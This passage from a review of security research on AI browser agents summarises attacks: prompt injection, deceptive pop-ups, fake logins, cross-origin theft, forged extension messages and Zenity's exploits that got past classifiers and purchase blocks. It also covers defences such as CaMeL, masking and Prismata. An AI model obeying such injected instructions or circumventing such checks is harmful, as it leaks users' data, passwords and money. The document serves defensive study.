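The average drift rate fell from 58% to 43%, but the newer models entered false paths about as often as the older ones, if Llama is left out. Zhan and colleagues conclude that the two weaknesses are independent, and even that resistance to one often increases vulnerability to the other. The second claim doesn't fit these results well, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 did best on both tests, as did Claude 3.5 Sonnet among the older models that used their tools. Independence is more plausible, since a statistical model trained to predict which attacks of one type would succeed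 did barely better than chance on the other type, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 entered more than half the false paths despite having the lowest drift rate. Testing an agent only on false facts therefore doesn't show that it will handle false paths.

Both defences tested made the agents worse at their ordinary tasks. The first, a filter that discards text to which a language model assigns a low probability, cut the success rate of attacks using false facts from 41% to 22%, and of those using false paths from 48.5% to zero. But with the filter in place, the agents completed only 48% of their tasks when nobody was attacking, down from 83%. The second defence instructed agents to scrutinise what their tools returned. It cut the success rate of false-fact attacks to 14% and again stopped all false-path attacks, but task completion without an attack fell to 54%. Under this instruction, the agents rejected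 genuine papers as well.

### Pop-ups and extra form fields

A "dark pattern" is an interface designed to steer people into choices they did not intend. A familiar example is the countdown timer on a discount that never ends. *Harness Matters* treats deceptive website design as a separate class of attack from injected prompts, and tests whether such design can get an agent to reveal private information, download a suspicious file or grant a permission such as camera access.

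*When Bots Take the Bait* (Wu, Hong et al., 2026) measured how well such devices work. The test pages covered shopping, job applications, travel planning, surveys and e-mail, and each had an added pop-up or form field. Every addition paired a harmful request with one of five inducements: a trusted name, urgency, the claim that most people had already agreed, a reward, or the suggestion that the request was simply the next step. Five open-source agents, all running on GPT-4o, attempted 500 tasks each. On average, they did what the attacker wanted in 67.5% of cases, ranging from 63% for Skyvern to 72% for LiteWebAgent.

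Attacks that used trusted names or false next steps succeeded most often, at 76% each, and those that used urgency succeeded least often, at 63%. The agents granted unnecessary permissions in 81% of cases but gave up bank details and identity numbers in only 56%. Model developers have trained their models to be careful with obviously sensitive data, and most of the failed attacks ended in an explicit refusal. Requests for the user's location and buttons that allow access to the camera triggered far fewer refusals.

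The researchers also varied what the agent knew beforehand. In some tasks, the agent's background information contradicted the page, and in others it didn't. For instance, the background information might include a bank's correct web address, while the message came from an address with one letter changed. Agents rarely used such facts to spot the deception, so having them made almost no difference. When the request looked compatible with the user's goal, attacks succeeded in 72% of cases with a contradiction and 75% without one. When the request plainly conflicted with the goal, the rates were 53% and 55%.

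A smaller experiment suggests that much of the problem remains even when a page doesn't try to persuade the agent. On a course registration form, agents complied in 78% of cases when the page said that the extra steps were needed to complete the registration. With no added wording, they still complied in 55%, possibly because an agent asked to fill in a form fills in whatever fields it finds. Each agent's percentages are consistent with only 12 attempts per condition, so the exact difference between the two rates is uncertain, but 55% is high enough to matter.

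The attacks' success rate fell by 12.4% when the researchers put the pop-ups on copies of pages from 26 real websites. They attribute the drop to agents getting lost or clicking the wrong element. Similar incompetence protected some agents in the WASP tests. When an agent either complied or refused, it complied more than 70% of the time.

Instructions in the harness to avoid harm helped little. SeeAct, one of the five agents, was already instructed to stop when an action would be harmful, and attacks on it succeeded in 66% of cases. Wu and colleagues therefore built Supervisor, a program that checks each action before the agent carries it out. At the start of a task, Supervisor extracts facts from the background information and uses the user's request to set limits on the kinds of action and amount of personal data the task should require. It then uses a language model to compare each planned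 action with those facts and limits. For example, if a user has asked only to read reviews, Supervisor blocks a download.

Supervisor reduced the attack success rate by 78.1% on average, so roughly one attack in six still succeeded. It increased running time by 7.7%, and agents completed 79.0% of ordinary tasks with it, compared with 81.7% without it. AGrail, an existing defence that also checks actions, reduced successful attacks by 63.9% but lowered task completion to 72.4%. General safety advice in the agent's standing instructions added almost no overhead but was the least effective defence tested.

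These results probably overstate how well Supervisor works. The researchers built their attacks by making the page contradict the background information or request more than the user's goal required, and Supervisor checks for exactly those two conflicts. In one case where Supervisor succeeded, the background information stated that the job application required no sensitive data, so a pop-up asking for an identity number contradicted it. Real users seldom provide that information. When a user said only "complete the form", Supervisor sometimes treated requests for private information as appropriate. The researchers also leave open how well it would work against an attacker who knew about it.

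### An unnecessary login

Many websites interrupt visitors with a request to log in, which is necessary for only some tasks. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) exploited this uncertainty in *LoginTrap*. They copied 80 web pages and added a pop-up to each. Each pop-up had a message that logging in was necessary to continue, a button that opened a fake login page, and a button that closed the pop-up. The message was tailored to the page but not to the user's task, which the attacker in this test doesn't know. A language model wrote the messages and revised those that failed to persuade two other models in a preliminary check.

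The researchers ran the agent Browser Use on 1,175 ordinary tasks with four models: GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3.2. On average, the agent clicked through to the false login page in 93% of tasks and entered sensitive data there in 86%. Across three different agents using GPT-4o, the rate of entering data averaged 79% and ranged from 68% to 89%.

Gemini and Claude had the smallest gap between clicking and entering data. According to Guo and colleagues, these models were more likely to finish the login once they had treated it as part of the task, though they weren't necessarily easier to mislead at first. GPT-4o and DeepSeek more often left the form incomplete or went back to the original task.

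Guo and colleagues class the attack as indirect prompt injection, and the pop-up does contain an instruction. But login requests on genuine websites use similar words. An agent trained to ignore suspicious commands still has to decide whether this login is necessary for this task, which depends on facts about the website. The test also gave the agent synthetic private data with each task, so the results don't apply to agents that never receive any. The researchers say existing defences reduced the leaks without eliminating them, but they give no figures.

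### Comparisons with people

Criminals used fake login pages and urgent pop-ups on people long before agents existed. *WAAA! Web Adversaries Against Agentic Browsers* (2026) argues that earlier security research on browser agents concentrated on prompt injection and overlooked these older tricks. Its taxonomy contains 20 attacks, some from the web and some specific to language models, and the researchers implemented 18. They found that ten web threats can return, often in "amplified" forms, because the agent can't tell a step in its task from a traditional attack. They then tried 14 of the attacks on four major models from several companies, and the attacks worked across the models.

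This is good evidence that the older tricks work on agents, but it doesn't show whether they work better on agents than on people. Kohlbrenner, a researcher quoted by the University of Washington, says agents are "still open to attacks that human users wouldn't fall for". That is true almost by definition for instructions hidden in a page's code, since people don't see them. It is much less obvious for a false login page or a misleading article, which people can see and often believe.

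The experiments by Zhan and colleagues, Wu and colleagues and Guo and colleagues had no human participants, so their success rates can't show that agents are easier to fool than people. Some of the tests would be hard for anyone. A person judging a claim from only ten passages, five of them false, would also make many mistakes, and a student who found a survey with 450 citations would probably open it. But probably few people would type an identity number into a shopping pop-up two-thirds of the time. To find out, researchers would have to give people the same pages and tasks, with something of their own at stake.

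Deceiving an agent could do more harm than deceiving a person, even if the agent were no more gullible. A person deceived by a page loses their own data, and the next visitor may be more wary. Copies of one agent share a model and a harness, so a page that deceives one copy is likely to deceive many others, and the attacker can keep trying. In the LoginTrap tests with Browser Use, each of the 80 pages obtained private data at least once within nine attempts.

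## Browser agents acting across a user's logged-in sites

A deceptive page can exploit only the access an agent has, and an agent in the user's own browser has a great deal. People stay logged in to their e-mail, bank and shopping sites for weeks. They can still visit unfamiliar pages fairly safely because the browser limits each site's access to data from other sites. An agent that works across all of these sites undoes much of that separation.

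### A bank and a hostile page in one browser

Suppose a user has a bank's site open in one tab and a hostile page in another. Both pages run code on the user's machine. The bank recognises the user by a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser attaches to its requests to the bank. Without a rule against it, code on the hostile page could load the bank's page using that cookie, read the balance and send it to the attacker.

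The same-origin policy, which the University of Washington dates to 1995, stops code from one origin from reading or changing another origin's pages, cookies or stored data unless the other site allows it. An origin is the combination of a scheme (such as https), a host (the site's domain name) and a port number. The rule also applies within a single page, so an advertisement embedded in a frame from another origin can't read the e-mail displayed around it.

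The same-origin policy restricts code that arrives with a web page, but it doesn't restrict the user, who can read a bank balance in one tab and type it into another. A browser agent can do the same. If an injection on a hostile page causes the agent to copy the balance into a form, the browser permits the agent to read the bank's page and fill in the form, and the attacker gets the balance.

### Seven browsers and a woman who likes cats

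Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, tested how far this problem extended to products that anyone could install. In late January and early February 2026 they examined seven browsers with agents, including OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, which they tested both with and without its Agent Mode. Their questions fell into three groups:

- What does the agent read? This covered embedded frames, other tabs, hidden elements and text scrolled out of view.
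- What can it do? The researchers checked whether it read what the user had typed, typed text itself, obeyed instructions on a page or ran its own code there.
- What does it remember from one site when the user moves to another?

In one test, a page said that Alice liked cats, and a frame embedded from a different origin said she liked horses. The researchers asked the agent which animals Alice liked. If it mentioned horses, it had read the frame. They counted a behaviour as present if they saw it once, and made at least three further attempts when an agent failed or refused.

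| Agent | Reads a frame from another site | Reads another site's open tab | Types into a page for the user | Obeyed the test page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Atlas, without Agent Mode | No | Through chat memory | With permission | With permission |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | Yes | No |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | No |
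| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords | No |
| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No | No |
| Brave Leo AI | No | With permission | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No |

Four of the agents could both read a frame from another site and type into a page. Once an injection succeeds, an attacker needs only those two abilities to steal data. Two of the four, Atlas in Agent Mode and Claude, also read passwords that the screen showed only as dots. Only Claude ran its own code inside pages, including frames from other sites. Claude is a browser extension with permission to work on every domain, whereas the other agents are built into their browsers.

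Only Atlas in Agent Mode sent data to an attacker. When the user asked for a summary of a page, Atlas included the contents of an embedded frame from another site. It then typed the summary into a form on the outer page, which automatically submitted it to the researchers' server. The attack also worked in reverse, with the frame stealing data from the page around it. This version is more dangerous in practice because sites with private data usually block other sites from embedding them, while many pages embed third-party ads.

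Even this demonstration used a simplified injection, since the researchers weren't trying to write a sophisticated one. They showed only that the preconditions for theft existed in Gemini, Claude and Comet. These three agents refused to follow the test page's instructions, so a theft would need a better injection. In a separate demonstration, Claude followed instructions in a frame to alter the page around it, but only after the user had confirmed in the chat.

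A third kind of attack needs no injection. Atlas, Gemini and Comet mixed information from different sites in their memories, and Comet once listed seven of Alice's favourite animals from pages it had read during earlier tests. Roesner and Kohlbrenner suggest that a fake bank site could exploit this mixing. The agent might recognise the site as fake during the visit, but weeks later give the fake number to a user who asks how to call the bank. They observed the mixing but didn't carry out the attack.

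Brave, Google and Microsoft sent thoughtful replies to the findings. OpenAI declined the report because it did not include a full end-to-end prompt injection attack. The University of Washington later said that Perplexity had also declined it and that Anthropic and Firefox had not responded. The university also disclosed that Microsoft, which makes Edge, had partly funded the research through gifts. OpenAI was right that the injection was incomplete, but the researchers were asking what an attacker could reach after a successful injection, and their demonstration answers that.

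### Two old attacks in a new form

In January 2026, Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* compared attacks on browser agents to cross-site scripting and cross-site request forgery, which web developers spent years learning to prevent.

In cross-site scripting, an attacker gets a trusted site to deliver the attacker's code as its own, for example by hiding it in a comment that the site fails to sanitize. Because the code comes from the right origin, the browser gives it full access to the site's pages. In request forgery, a hostile page causes the browser to send a request to another site, such as an order to a bank to transfer money. The browser attaches the bank's cookie, so the order appears to come from the user. Sites usually defend against request forgery by putting a secret token in their own forms, where other origins can't read it.

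That code doesn't stop an agent, because the agent opens the bank's real form and fills it in. The agent can also read the bank's reply, which an attacker ordinarily can't do with a forged request. But the attacker now has to persuade a model, which doesn't always work.

Trail of Bits, a security company, divides the agent's surroundings into four trust zones: the chat context, where the agent keeps its conversation and working notes; the servers of the company that runs the model; the websites where the user has private data, each a zone of its own; and the wider internet. It also names four ways data can cross between zones unsafely.

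| Violation | What crosses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Injection | A stranger's text enters the chat | The agent opens a malicious PDF |
| Context in | Private data enters the chat | The agent reads the user's inbox |
| Reverse context in | Data from the chat changes a site or the browser's records | The agent opens a link that logs the user in to the attacker's account |
| Context out | Data from the chat leaves in a request | The agent opens an address containing the user's name |

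Some of these flows are part of ordinary work, since an agent has to read the inbox to summarise it. Stealing an e-mail requires injection, context in and context out together, so a designer could stop the theft by reliably blocking any one of them. But context out is hard to block. Trail of Bits found that an agent could leak data even through web searches and lookups of approved domains.

Even a perfect same-origin policy for agents would not rule out attacks in which the attacker's text and the user's data are on the same site. Trail of Bits sent a malicious direct message on Instagram, and when the user asked for a summary, the agent collected contact names or pieces of other messages. It could send them out through Instagram's own chat, without anything crossing from one origin to another. The kettle review is also on the site that holds the user's address and payment card.

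Trail of Bits does not name the products it tested, because the vendors declined to coordinate disclosure. Users therefore can't tell from its account whether their browser was affected.

### Forged messages inside the browser

*Site Isolation is Dead*, by Lee, Keum and colleagues, presented at the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, describes an attack that, unlike those above, doesn't depend on how the model interprets a stranger's text. Modern browsers run each website in a separate process, an arrangement called site isolation. A malicious page that exploits a bug to take over its own process still needs a second bug to reach other sites.

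Agent software adds a privileged background process that receives the user's instructions, queries the model and acts on any site. This process also exchanges messages with scripts it places in web pages. An attacker who has taken over a page's process can forge these messages. In the extension Nanobrowser, the attacker can forge a message that starts a new task, and the background process passes the task to the model as the user's request.

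An ordinary injection reaches the model in the observation o, but this message replaces the request g, so even a model that could perfectly distinguish its user's words from the text of a web page would follow it.

Lee and colleagues studied two open-source browsers and seven extensions, including Sider, which has six million users. Forged tasks worked on eight of the nine. The exception, WebPilot, only reads and summarises pages, so an attacker has little to gain by forging tasks for it. On Nanobrowser, Eko and BrowserOS, the attacker could open pages, click buttons and type text. In one demonstration, BrowserOS fetched a paper from a test copy of a conference submission site and sent its abstract to the attacker.

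A second attack read the data stored by each of the nine agents. Seven leaked the access key for the user's AI service, and the other two leaked the user's name and e-mail address.

The attacker first needs a serious browser bug. The researchers used known bugs in an old version of Chromium, the open-source browser on which Chrome is based, and an updated browser is safe from those. But they also counted, on average, at least one new bug every two months that let a page run its own code in its process. Trail of Bits adds that many agentic browsers are weeks or months behind on Chromium's security updates.

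Forged tasks, at least, have a conventional remedy. The browser keeps its own record of where each message came from, and a hijacked page can't alter it. The background process can use that record to accept tasks only from the panel where the user types. Lee and colleagues say the programs they studied trusted these messages without checking them.

Claude's Chrome extension had a similar weakness in its messaging channel, which trusted every subdomain of claude.ai, according to Koi Security's *ShadowPrompt*. One subdomain had a cross-site scripting flaw, so any website could use it to send instructions to the extension without exploiting a bug in the browser itself. Anthropic fixed the problem in version 1.0.41, according to TechRadar's *No clicks, no permission prompts. Just visit a page*.

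### Calendar invitations, messages and password managers

At the Black Hat conference in August 2026, researchers from Zenity, which sells security for agents, presented complete attacks on five products. Zenity's *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities* calls these "0-click" attacks. The user never has to click on anything malicious, but does give the agent an everyday task that leads it to the attacker's text.

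| Product | What the hijacked agent did | Known response |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Comet | Sent local files to the attacker and handed over a 1Password vault | Perplexity blocked access to files, and Zenity bypassed the block twice |
| Claude in Chrome | Leaked Gmail messages, shared a whole Google Drive and helped take over Slack, X and Claude accounts | Zenity told Anthropic but names no fix |
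| ChatGPT Atlas | Sent phishing messages on WhatsApp and arranged an Amazon purchase | OpenAI acknowledged the report but issued no patch |
| Gemini in Chrome | Gave the attacker control of the machine through a programming tool, and deleted cloud servers | Zenity names no fix |
| Edge with Copilot | Corrupted a database and leaked the user's browsing history | Zenity names no fix |

The attack on Comet started with a calendar invitation that looked like an ordinary meeting request. When the user asked the agent to accept it, hidden instructions sent the agent to the attacker's site, which gave it further instructions. The agent could then read local files. If the user had unlocked the password manager 1Password, the agent could also operate it, and the attacker ended up with every stored password while the user was locked out.

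Zenity had published this attack before Black Hat, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported on 3 March. CyberScoop reports that Zenity told Perplexity about it in 2025 and that a fix followed in February 2026. 1Password said the root cause was in Comet. Perplexity and 1Password both released fixes, but The Decoder notes that users had to turn some of them on, so users who kept the default settings remained exposed.

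With Claude, the attack began with one malicious e-mail and a request to summarise the inbox. The attacker used Claude's ability to run code on any open page, and a second copy of Claude reset the passwords. The attack succeeded even when Claude was set to ask the user before acting.

Some attacks planted false entries in the browser's history after a single click by the user or the agent. The agent later treated these entries as facts about the user. This resembles the memory attack that Roesner and Kohlbrenner had described but not carried out. In Atlas, a planted entry led the agent to add the attacker to a private GitHub repository.

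Zenity's demonstrations show what skilled people could do after spending days adapting an attack, but they don't include success rates. The company also has a commercial interest in alarming results. Perplexity changed its software and OpenAI acknowledged the risk, which lends the findings some support. Zenity (2026) says in its account of the conference that some vendors patched quickly while others considered the behaviour intended, but it does not name them.

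OpenAI has since withdrawn Atlas. Its *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* (2026) set 9 August 2026 as the day Atlas would stop working and directed users to the ChatGPT desktop app and a Chrome extension. The Atlas findings don't show whether those replacements have the same weaknesses. The other products remained available. BGR's *OpenAI Has Already Discontinued Its Controversial ChatGPT Atlas Browser* named Comet, Chrome and Edge as alternatives in July, and Zenity still counted Claude in Chrome among the leading agentic browsers in August.

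### What an agent cannot do and what it will not do

Roesner and Kohlbrenner's table records what each agent did, but a "No" can have two different causes. Firefox's agent had no access to frames because Firefox sent it only the text of the outer page, and no wording on a web page could change that. Claude had access to the frame and could type into the page, but its training made it refuse the page's instructions. It might still obey a more persuasive page.

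It is hard to tell from outside whether an agent cannot access frames or is ignoring them. Atlas without Agent Mode ignored frames throughout the main tests, but in earlier trials it had sometimes included them in its summaries. The researchers suspect that it ignored them out of learned habit. If so, it could access them all along.

Refusing nearly every injection can still be inadequate protection on a busy website. Choi and colleagues' GPT-5.2 agent followed 0.2% of ordinary injections. If 10,000 such agents read a comment containing an injection under a popular post, and it succeeds at that rate, about 20 of them are hijacked. In *PleaseFix* (2026), Zenity co-founder Michael Bargury says that safety training is nonetheless the main protection in these browsers.

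Atlas had several other safeguards, and Zenity Labs' *Grand Theft Atlas* calls it the most hardened agentic browser the team had tested. Atlas was also the only browser to obey Roesner and Kohlbrenner's test page without asking permission, but in that test the user had told the agent to do whatever the page said, whereas Zenity attacked the product as a whole.

Four of the safeguards Zenity met depended on a model's judgement. Classifiers, which are models trained to sort content, screened for malicious pages, injected instructions and unintended actions on sensitive sites. A standing instruction required the agent to ask before sending messages. Zenity got past all four by changing the presentation and wording of its pages, and Atlas sent the phishing messages to every WhatsApp contact.

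The fifth safeguard, in the program's code, prevented the agent from clicking Amazon's final purchase button. Zenity tried for a couple of days and couldn't get past it. The hijacked agent then asked Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, to place the order, and Rufus did. Zenity had reported both Atlas attacks to OpenAI on 11 January 2026, before Roesner and Kohlbrenner began their tests. OpenAI therefore already had a working injection when it found that their report lacked one.

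Software limits can therefore fail too. Perplexity's block on local files missed some ways of writing a file's address, and Zenity quickly bypassed the rules meant to keep Gemini and Edge away from services running on the user's own machine. Still, engineers can close a gap in a rule and test that it stays closed, whereas retraining a model doesn't guarantee that it will resist the next injection. The mistake in the Amazon purchase was different, because the rule covered one button when the user needed protection from any unauthorised purchase.

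Strict limits also make an agent less useful. Firefox AI Mode was the least risky browser in the Washington tests and had the fewest abilities. Vendors can later remove limits. Copilot in Edge couldn't type into a page in February, but by August Zenity had used it to corrupt a database, so Microsoft had probably given it more abilities.

Asking the user to approve each step is a weak safeguard because people tire of the requests and stop reading them. Roesner and Kohlbrenner recommend avoiding agentic browsers for now, and their project website warns particularly against Claude for Chrome because it can run code inside pages. Anthropic bars Claude from some sensitive sites, including banks. This protects the user's bank account from a malicious page open in another tab, but Zenity's attack on Claude went through the user's email inbox, where other sites send password resets.

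## Keeping one site's content from directing actions on another

Barring an agent from banking sites is a simple case of a broader defence, in which ordinary software limits what the agent can do, whatever a web page has persuaded it to attempt. An injection needs two things to succeed. Hostile text has to reach the model that chooses the actions, and the action the attacker wants has to be available. Software outside the model can withhold the text, block the action, or both. If aₜ is the action the agent chooses at step t and g is the user's request, the software carries out aₜ only if

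aₜ ∈ A(g),

where A(g) is the set of actions that the request calls for. When the software works out A(g) from the request alone, nothing on a web page can enlarge it. The model may still believe what a stranger wrote, and several of the research designs assume that it will.

### A guarded purchase

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy the best-reviewed kettle from a named shop for at most £40.

1. Before the agent opens a page, the software derives its permissions from the request. The agent may read listings and reviews, change the basket, and place one order of up to £40. The user confirms these limits.
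2. The product page loads. The software replaces each review with a placeholder, such as "review 7", and passes the rest to the model that plans the task.
3. The planner asks a second, isolated model to rate each review from 1 to 5. Review 7 tells AI agents to change the user's delivery address. The isolated model may fall for this, but it has no tools and can return only a number.
4. The planner chooses a kettle and puts it in the basket, which the permissions allow.
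5. Suppose a similar instruction reaches the planner anyway, through a seller's description that nobody had marked as untrusted. The planner tries to submit a new address. The software recognises a change of address, which is not among the permissions, and blocks it.
6. At the checkout, the software checks that the total is no more than £40 and that the agent hasn't already placed an order.

An instruction planted in review 7 can still raise its kettle's rating to 5. The isolated model reads each review separately, so one planted instruction changes only one rating, but an attacker who writes most of the reviews can decide which kettle wins.

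This example combines parts of several designs. The designs differ mainly in how finely they divide the web and whom they trust to mark the divisions.

### Lists of sites and lists of requests

The coarsest way to divide an agent's access is by site. In December 2025, Google announced that Chrome would use "Agent Origin Sets" to limit its agent to origins relevant to the user's task. According to CyberInsider's *Google launches new security architecture for AI agents in Chrome*, each task has one list of sites that the agent may only read and another of sites where it may also act. A separate model, the User Alignment Critic, checks whether each proposed action serves the user's goal and can veto it. 9to5Google reports that the critic receives a description of the action but no unfiltered web content, so a page can't pass instructions to it directly. Chrome also asks the user to approve purchases.

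If Chrome chooses the lists well and enforces them fully, a hostile page can't make the agent read or change a site that isn't on them. Tests from outside Google suggest that the protection has had gaps. About two months after the announcement, Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that Chrome's agent still read a frame from another site. They may have tested a version without the new limits, or Chrome may have treated the frame as relevant. Site lists also do little about the kettle review, because the review, the user's address and the order button all belong to the same shop, so protection there depends on the critic's judgement and the user's approval.

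Finer limits require knowing what a click does, and a click at a given point on the screen might open a review or place an order. *ceLLMate* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) instead checks the requests that the browser sends to a site's servers, because any change to the user's account involves one. The website publishes a list of these requests with their meanings, such as "place order", and it or another trusted party supplies policies for them. A language model that sees only the user's instructions and the policies selects the narrowest suitable set and fills in details such as a spending limit. The user confirms the selection, and a Chrome extension enforces it. The extension can also count orders, because an agent with only a $50 limit could check out two baskets at $49 each.

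The design depends on trusting the browser, the user's wording and whoever writes the lists and policies. If that trust is justified, the extension blocks every forbidden request before it leaves the browser, whatever led the agent to make it. If a site's list is incomplete, the actions missing from it get no extra protection. The extension also doesn't track what prompted a permitted request, so reviews can still determine which kettle the agent orders.

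Meng and colleagues report that ceLLMate blocked the attacks in the WASP tests and added 7% to 15% to response times. Models chose the right policies more than 94% of the time, which leaves some errors for the user to catch. The design also grants no permissions for vague requests, such as "purchase a coffee maker" without a named shop. The largest practical burden is on websites, which would have to write and maintain the lists. The researchers wrote one for GitLab by hand, and it covered 51 operations.

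### Planning without reading

CaMeL, the 2025 design that tracks where data came from, separates planning from reading. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes one model that sees only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program, and a second that reads e-mails and other untrusted text but has no tools. Whatever the second model extracts becomes a value in the program, tagged with its source and with who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy checks the tags and allows or denies the call.

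An e-mail can't add a step to the plan because the model that writes the plan never receives the e-mail. Hostile text can still corrupt a value used in a legitimate step, such as the destination of a delivery, and the tags address this weakness. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) contrasts this with a sandbox that allows e-mail. A hijacked agent in that sandbox could still send private data in an ordinary-looking message, whereas CaMeL can block the message because of where its contents came from. The guarantee depends on the program that runs the plan and on well-written policies. The protection can also prevent useful work. In Choi and colleagues' simulated office, the agent failed most of its ordinary tasks with the strict version that stopped every forged-data attack.

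That office had tools with clear meanings, such as one that sends an e-mail. On the web, an agent clicks something like element 101, which might post a comment or reset a password, and it can't know which buttons exist until it opens the page. *Prismata* (Villa, Tan and colleagues, 2026) argues that CaMeL's advance planning therefore can't transfer directly to websites.

In *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*, by Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, the site's owner marks the regions that outsiders can write to, and software replaces them with placeholders before the planner sees the page. The planner can query an isolated model about any one region. The answer must be true or false, a number, a date, or one of at most ten options that the planner supplied, so it can't contain a sentence telling the agent to open another site.

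If the owner is honest and every label is correct, strangers' text can't give the planner instructions, even when it completely controls the isolated model, but it can still make that model return a false answer. Suppose the user asks the agent to invite a colleague to a project called "dotfiles". The project names are hidden from the planner, so it queries the isolated model about each project in turn and acts on the first "yes". An attacker who triggers a false "yes" for their own project can get the agent to send the invitation from that project instead.

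Nikolić and colleagues tested masking on 100 tasks across ten websites they had built, and it preserved the agents' success rates. It raised the typical cost by 5% to 84%, depending on the model and type of task. Of the 41 types of task they tried on GitLab, four became impossible because the answer was free text, such as a contributor's name. Agents could complete these when the researchers let the isolated model return text that the user had approved.

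The researchers strengthened the WASP attacks for the security test because the originals no longer worked on recent models. The new attacks succeeded 17% of the time against an unprotected Claude Sonnet 4, 8% with a warning in its instructions, and never with masking. When one hostile region was wrongly marked as trusted, the rate with masking rose to 6%. These rates are rough because there were only 12 attack goals, but they show that masking depends on correct labels. A language model can infer the labels from a page's structure, with the text removed. Compared with hand labels, it missed about 7% of the types of untrusted element on Booking.com and 10% on GitLab, but none on Reddit. Because inferred labels can miss untrusted elements, the guarantee no longer strictly holds when they are used.

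### Permissions inferred from the page

Prismata relies on how web page elements are nested, so it needs no labels from site owners. A "change address" button, for example, might sit inside a settings panel, which sits inside the main page. For each button, link or form field, a language model judges whether the user's task requires it. The model receives only the user's request, that element and the elements that enclose it, so a review elsewhere on the page can't affect the judgement.

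A second check handles cases where the enclosing elements themselves contain text written by strangers. It starts with the outermost element and works inwards, giving each layer a final label before revealing the next. Once it finds a heading such as "Reviews", it treats everything in that section as untrusted. The software then hides that content or, if the task requires it, lets the agent read it but not click anything. When the two checks disagree, the stricter permission applies.

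The guarantee is that an attacker's text can influence an element's permission only if the text lies on that element's own chain and no warning sign, such as a heading, comes before it. Villa and colleagues looked for this arrangement in 90,408 pieces of untrusted content and found 94 cases, or 0.1%. That percentage understates the risk, because most of the content contained nothing to click or fill in. Among the 1,086 pieces that did, 8.7% lacked a warning sign, although most of these cases were ordinary links. The researchers used language models to label the content, so the counts include any errors the models made. The model that assigns permissions can also make mistakes without an attacker's influence.

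The main tests exposed GPT-5.4-mini to three kinds of hostile pop-up on WebArena, a set of working copies of websites. An attack counted as successful if the agent interacted with the pop-up.

| Pop-up | Attacks that succeeded, without and with Prismata | Tasks completed, without and with Prismata |
|---|---|---|
| Offers a false shortcut | 64%, 2% | 11%, 24% |
| Claims the task is finished | 93%, 0% | 2%, 25% |
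| Tells the agent to ignore its instructions | 100%, 0% | 0%, 20% |
| None | – | 30%, 27% |

When there was no attack, the agent completed about one-ninth fewer tasks with Prismata than without it. The pop-ups were a fairly easy test, because no ordinary task requires an advertisement and the software can remove it. A hostile review that the agent must read is harder to deal with. The WASP attacks were a weak test of Prismata, since only one of 42 succeeded even without it. The system also works only with text, not screenshots, and it isn't designed to stop fake reviews from influencing a purchase.

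### One origin, several authors

Masking and Prismata both trust what a site's developers wrote, but many pages also run code from other companies. If a shop puts an advertisement in a frame from another origin, the same-origin policy separates the frame from the shop's page. But if the shop loads an advertising script directly into its page, the browser runs the script under the shop's origin and treats whatever the script adds as the shop's.

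*WebMCP-Phalanx* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026) examines WebMCP, a draft web standard that lets pages offer agents ready-made tools such as "checkout". A shop's own code, its advertising software and its visitor-tracking scripts can all register tools under the same origin. In the paper's tests, a hostile script succeeded every time it tried to remove or overwrite the shop's tools. The paper's system gives each script an unforgeable credential for the tools it registers, which stopped all of those attacks.

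The credential doesn't show whether its holder belongs to the shop or the advertiser. A hostile script can register a new tool and hide instructions in its description. Such attacks succeeded in 69 of 80 attempts with no defence. Trust labels based on the credentials didn't help, and 71 of 80 attempts succeeded, because the hostile tools also counted as trusted. When an isolated model also checked the descriptions, none succeeded. With this protection the agent completed 56 of its 80 tasks, compared with 61 when there was no attack and no defence, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But an attacker who knew the isolated model's instructions got past it with 15 of 16 attacks by moving the hostile wording into the tool's name. Lee, Chang and colleagues therefore want browsers to record which script created each tool, and sites to declare which scripts they trust.

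*What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026) measured how common this mixing is. On 1,270 home pages collected in September 2026, an average of 10% of elements belonged to third parties according to the browser's usual records, and 23% did when Iqbal's software also recorded which script had created or changed each element. The usual records missed 90% of the third-party elements that accept typed text. An agent that hides frames from unrelated sites, as Chrome's does, would still treat the missed elements as the site's own.

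Iqbal's system, INTACT, combines these records with a different way of planning, in which the model considers one element at a time. The model receives the user's request, that element and a list of the operations chosen so far, but not the text of any other element. The software allows an operation only if the element supports it. For instance, text in a plain paragraph can't make the agent click, because the paragraph has nothing to click. The user must consent before the agent acts on anything from a third party.

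This design relies on the browser, the site's own servers and scripts, and the software that records authorship. It guarantees that the agent never uses one element's text to decide how to act on another, and never acts on a third-party element without consent. An attacker can still distract the agent from the part of the page it needs.

Iqbal planted attacks on copies of 1,091 real pages and told the model to obey them, to simulate an agent that an attacker had fully persuaded. A conventional planner, which reads the whole page at once, followed 73% of the attacks. With INTACT, 13% of the attacks led to a proposed step, which the user would have had to approve. Nearly all of these steps involved the attacker's own elements, such as a "Continue" button that looked like part of a form. INTACT never copied the private data that the attacker asked for.

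The guarantee has a gap in the kettle example, because INTACT treats a customer's review as the shop's content if the shop's own server delivers it. The review's text still can't affect the decision about the address button, but the agent could follow a link in the review without asking. Masking and Prismata are designed to catch this kind of content, though they may miss what an advertising script adds.

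INTACT also can't compare values in different elements, so it would struggle to find the cheapest kettle. Iqbal estimates that on 3.7% of tasks, the conventional planner chose suitable elements and INTACT didn't. The true figure is probably higher, because the language model that judged the plans couldn't decide about roughly a third of them, and nobody carried out the plans. INTACT took a median of 83 seconds to plan, compared with 2.5 seconds for the conventional planner, though Iqbal expects that running more steps in parallel would remove most of the delay.

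### When strangers' words decide the next step

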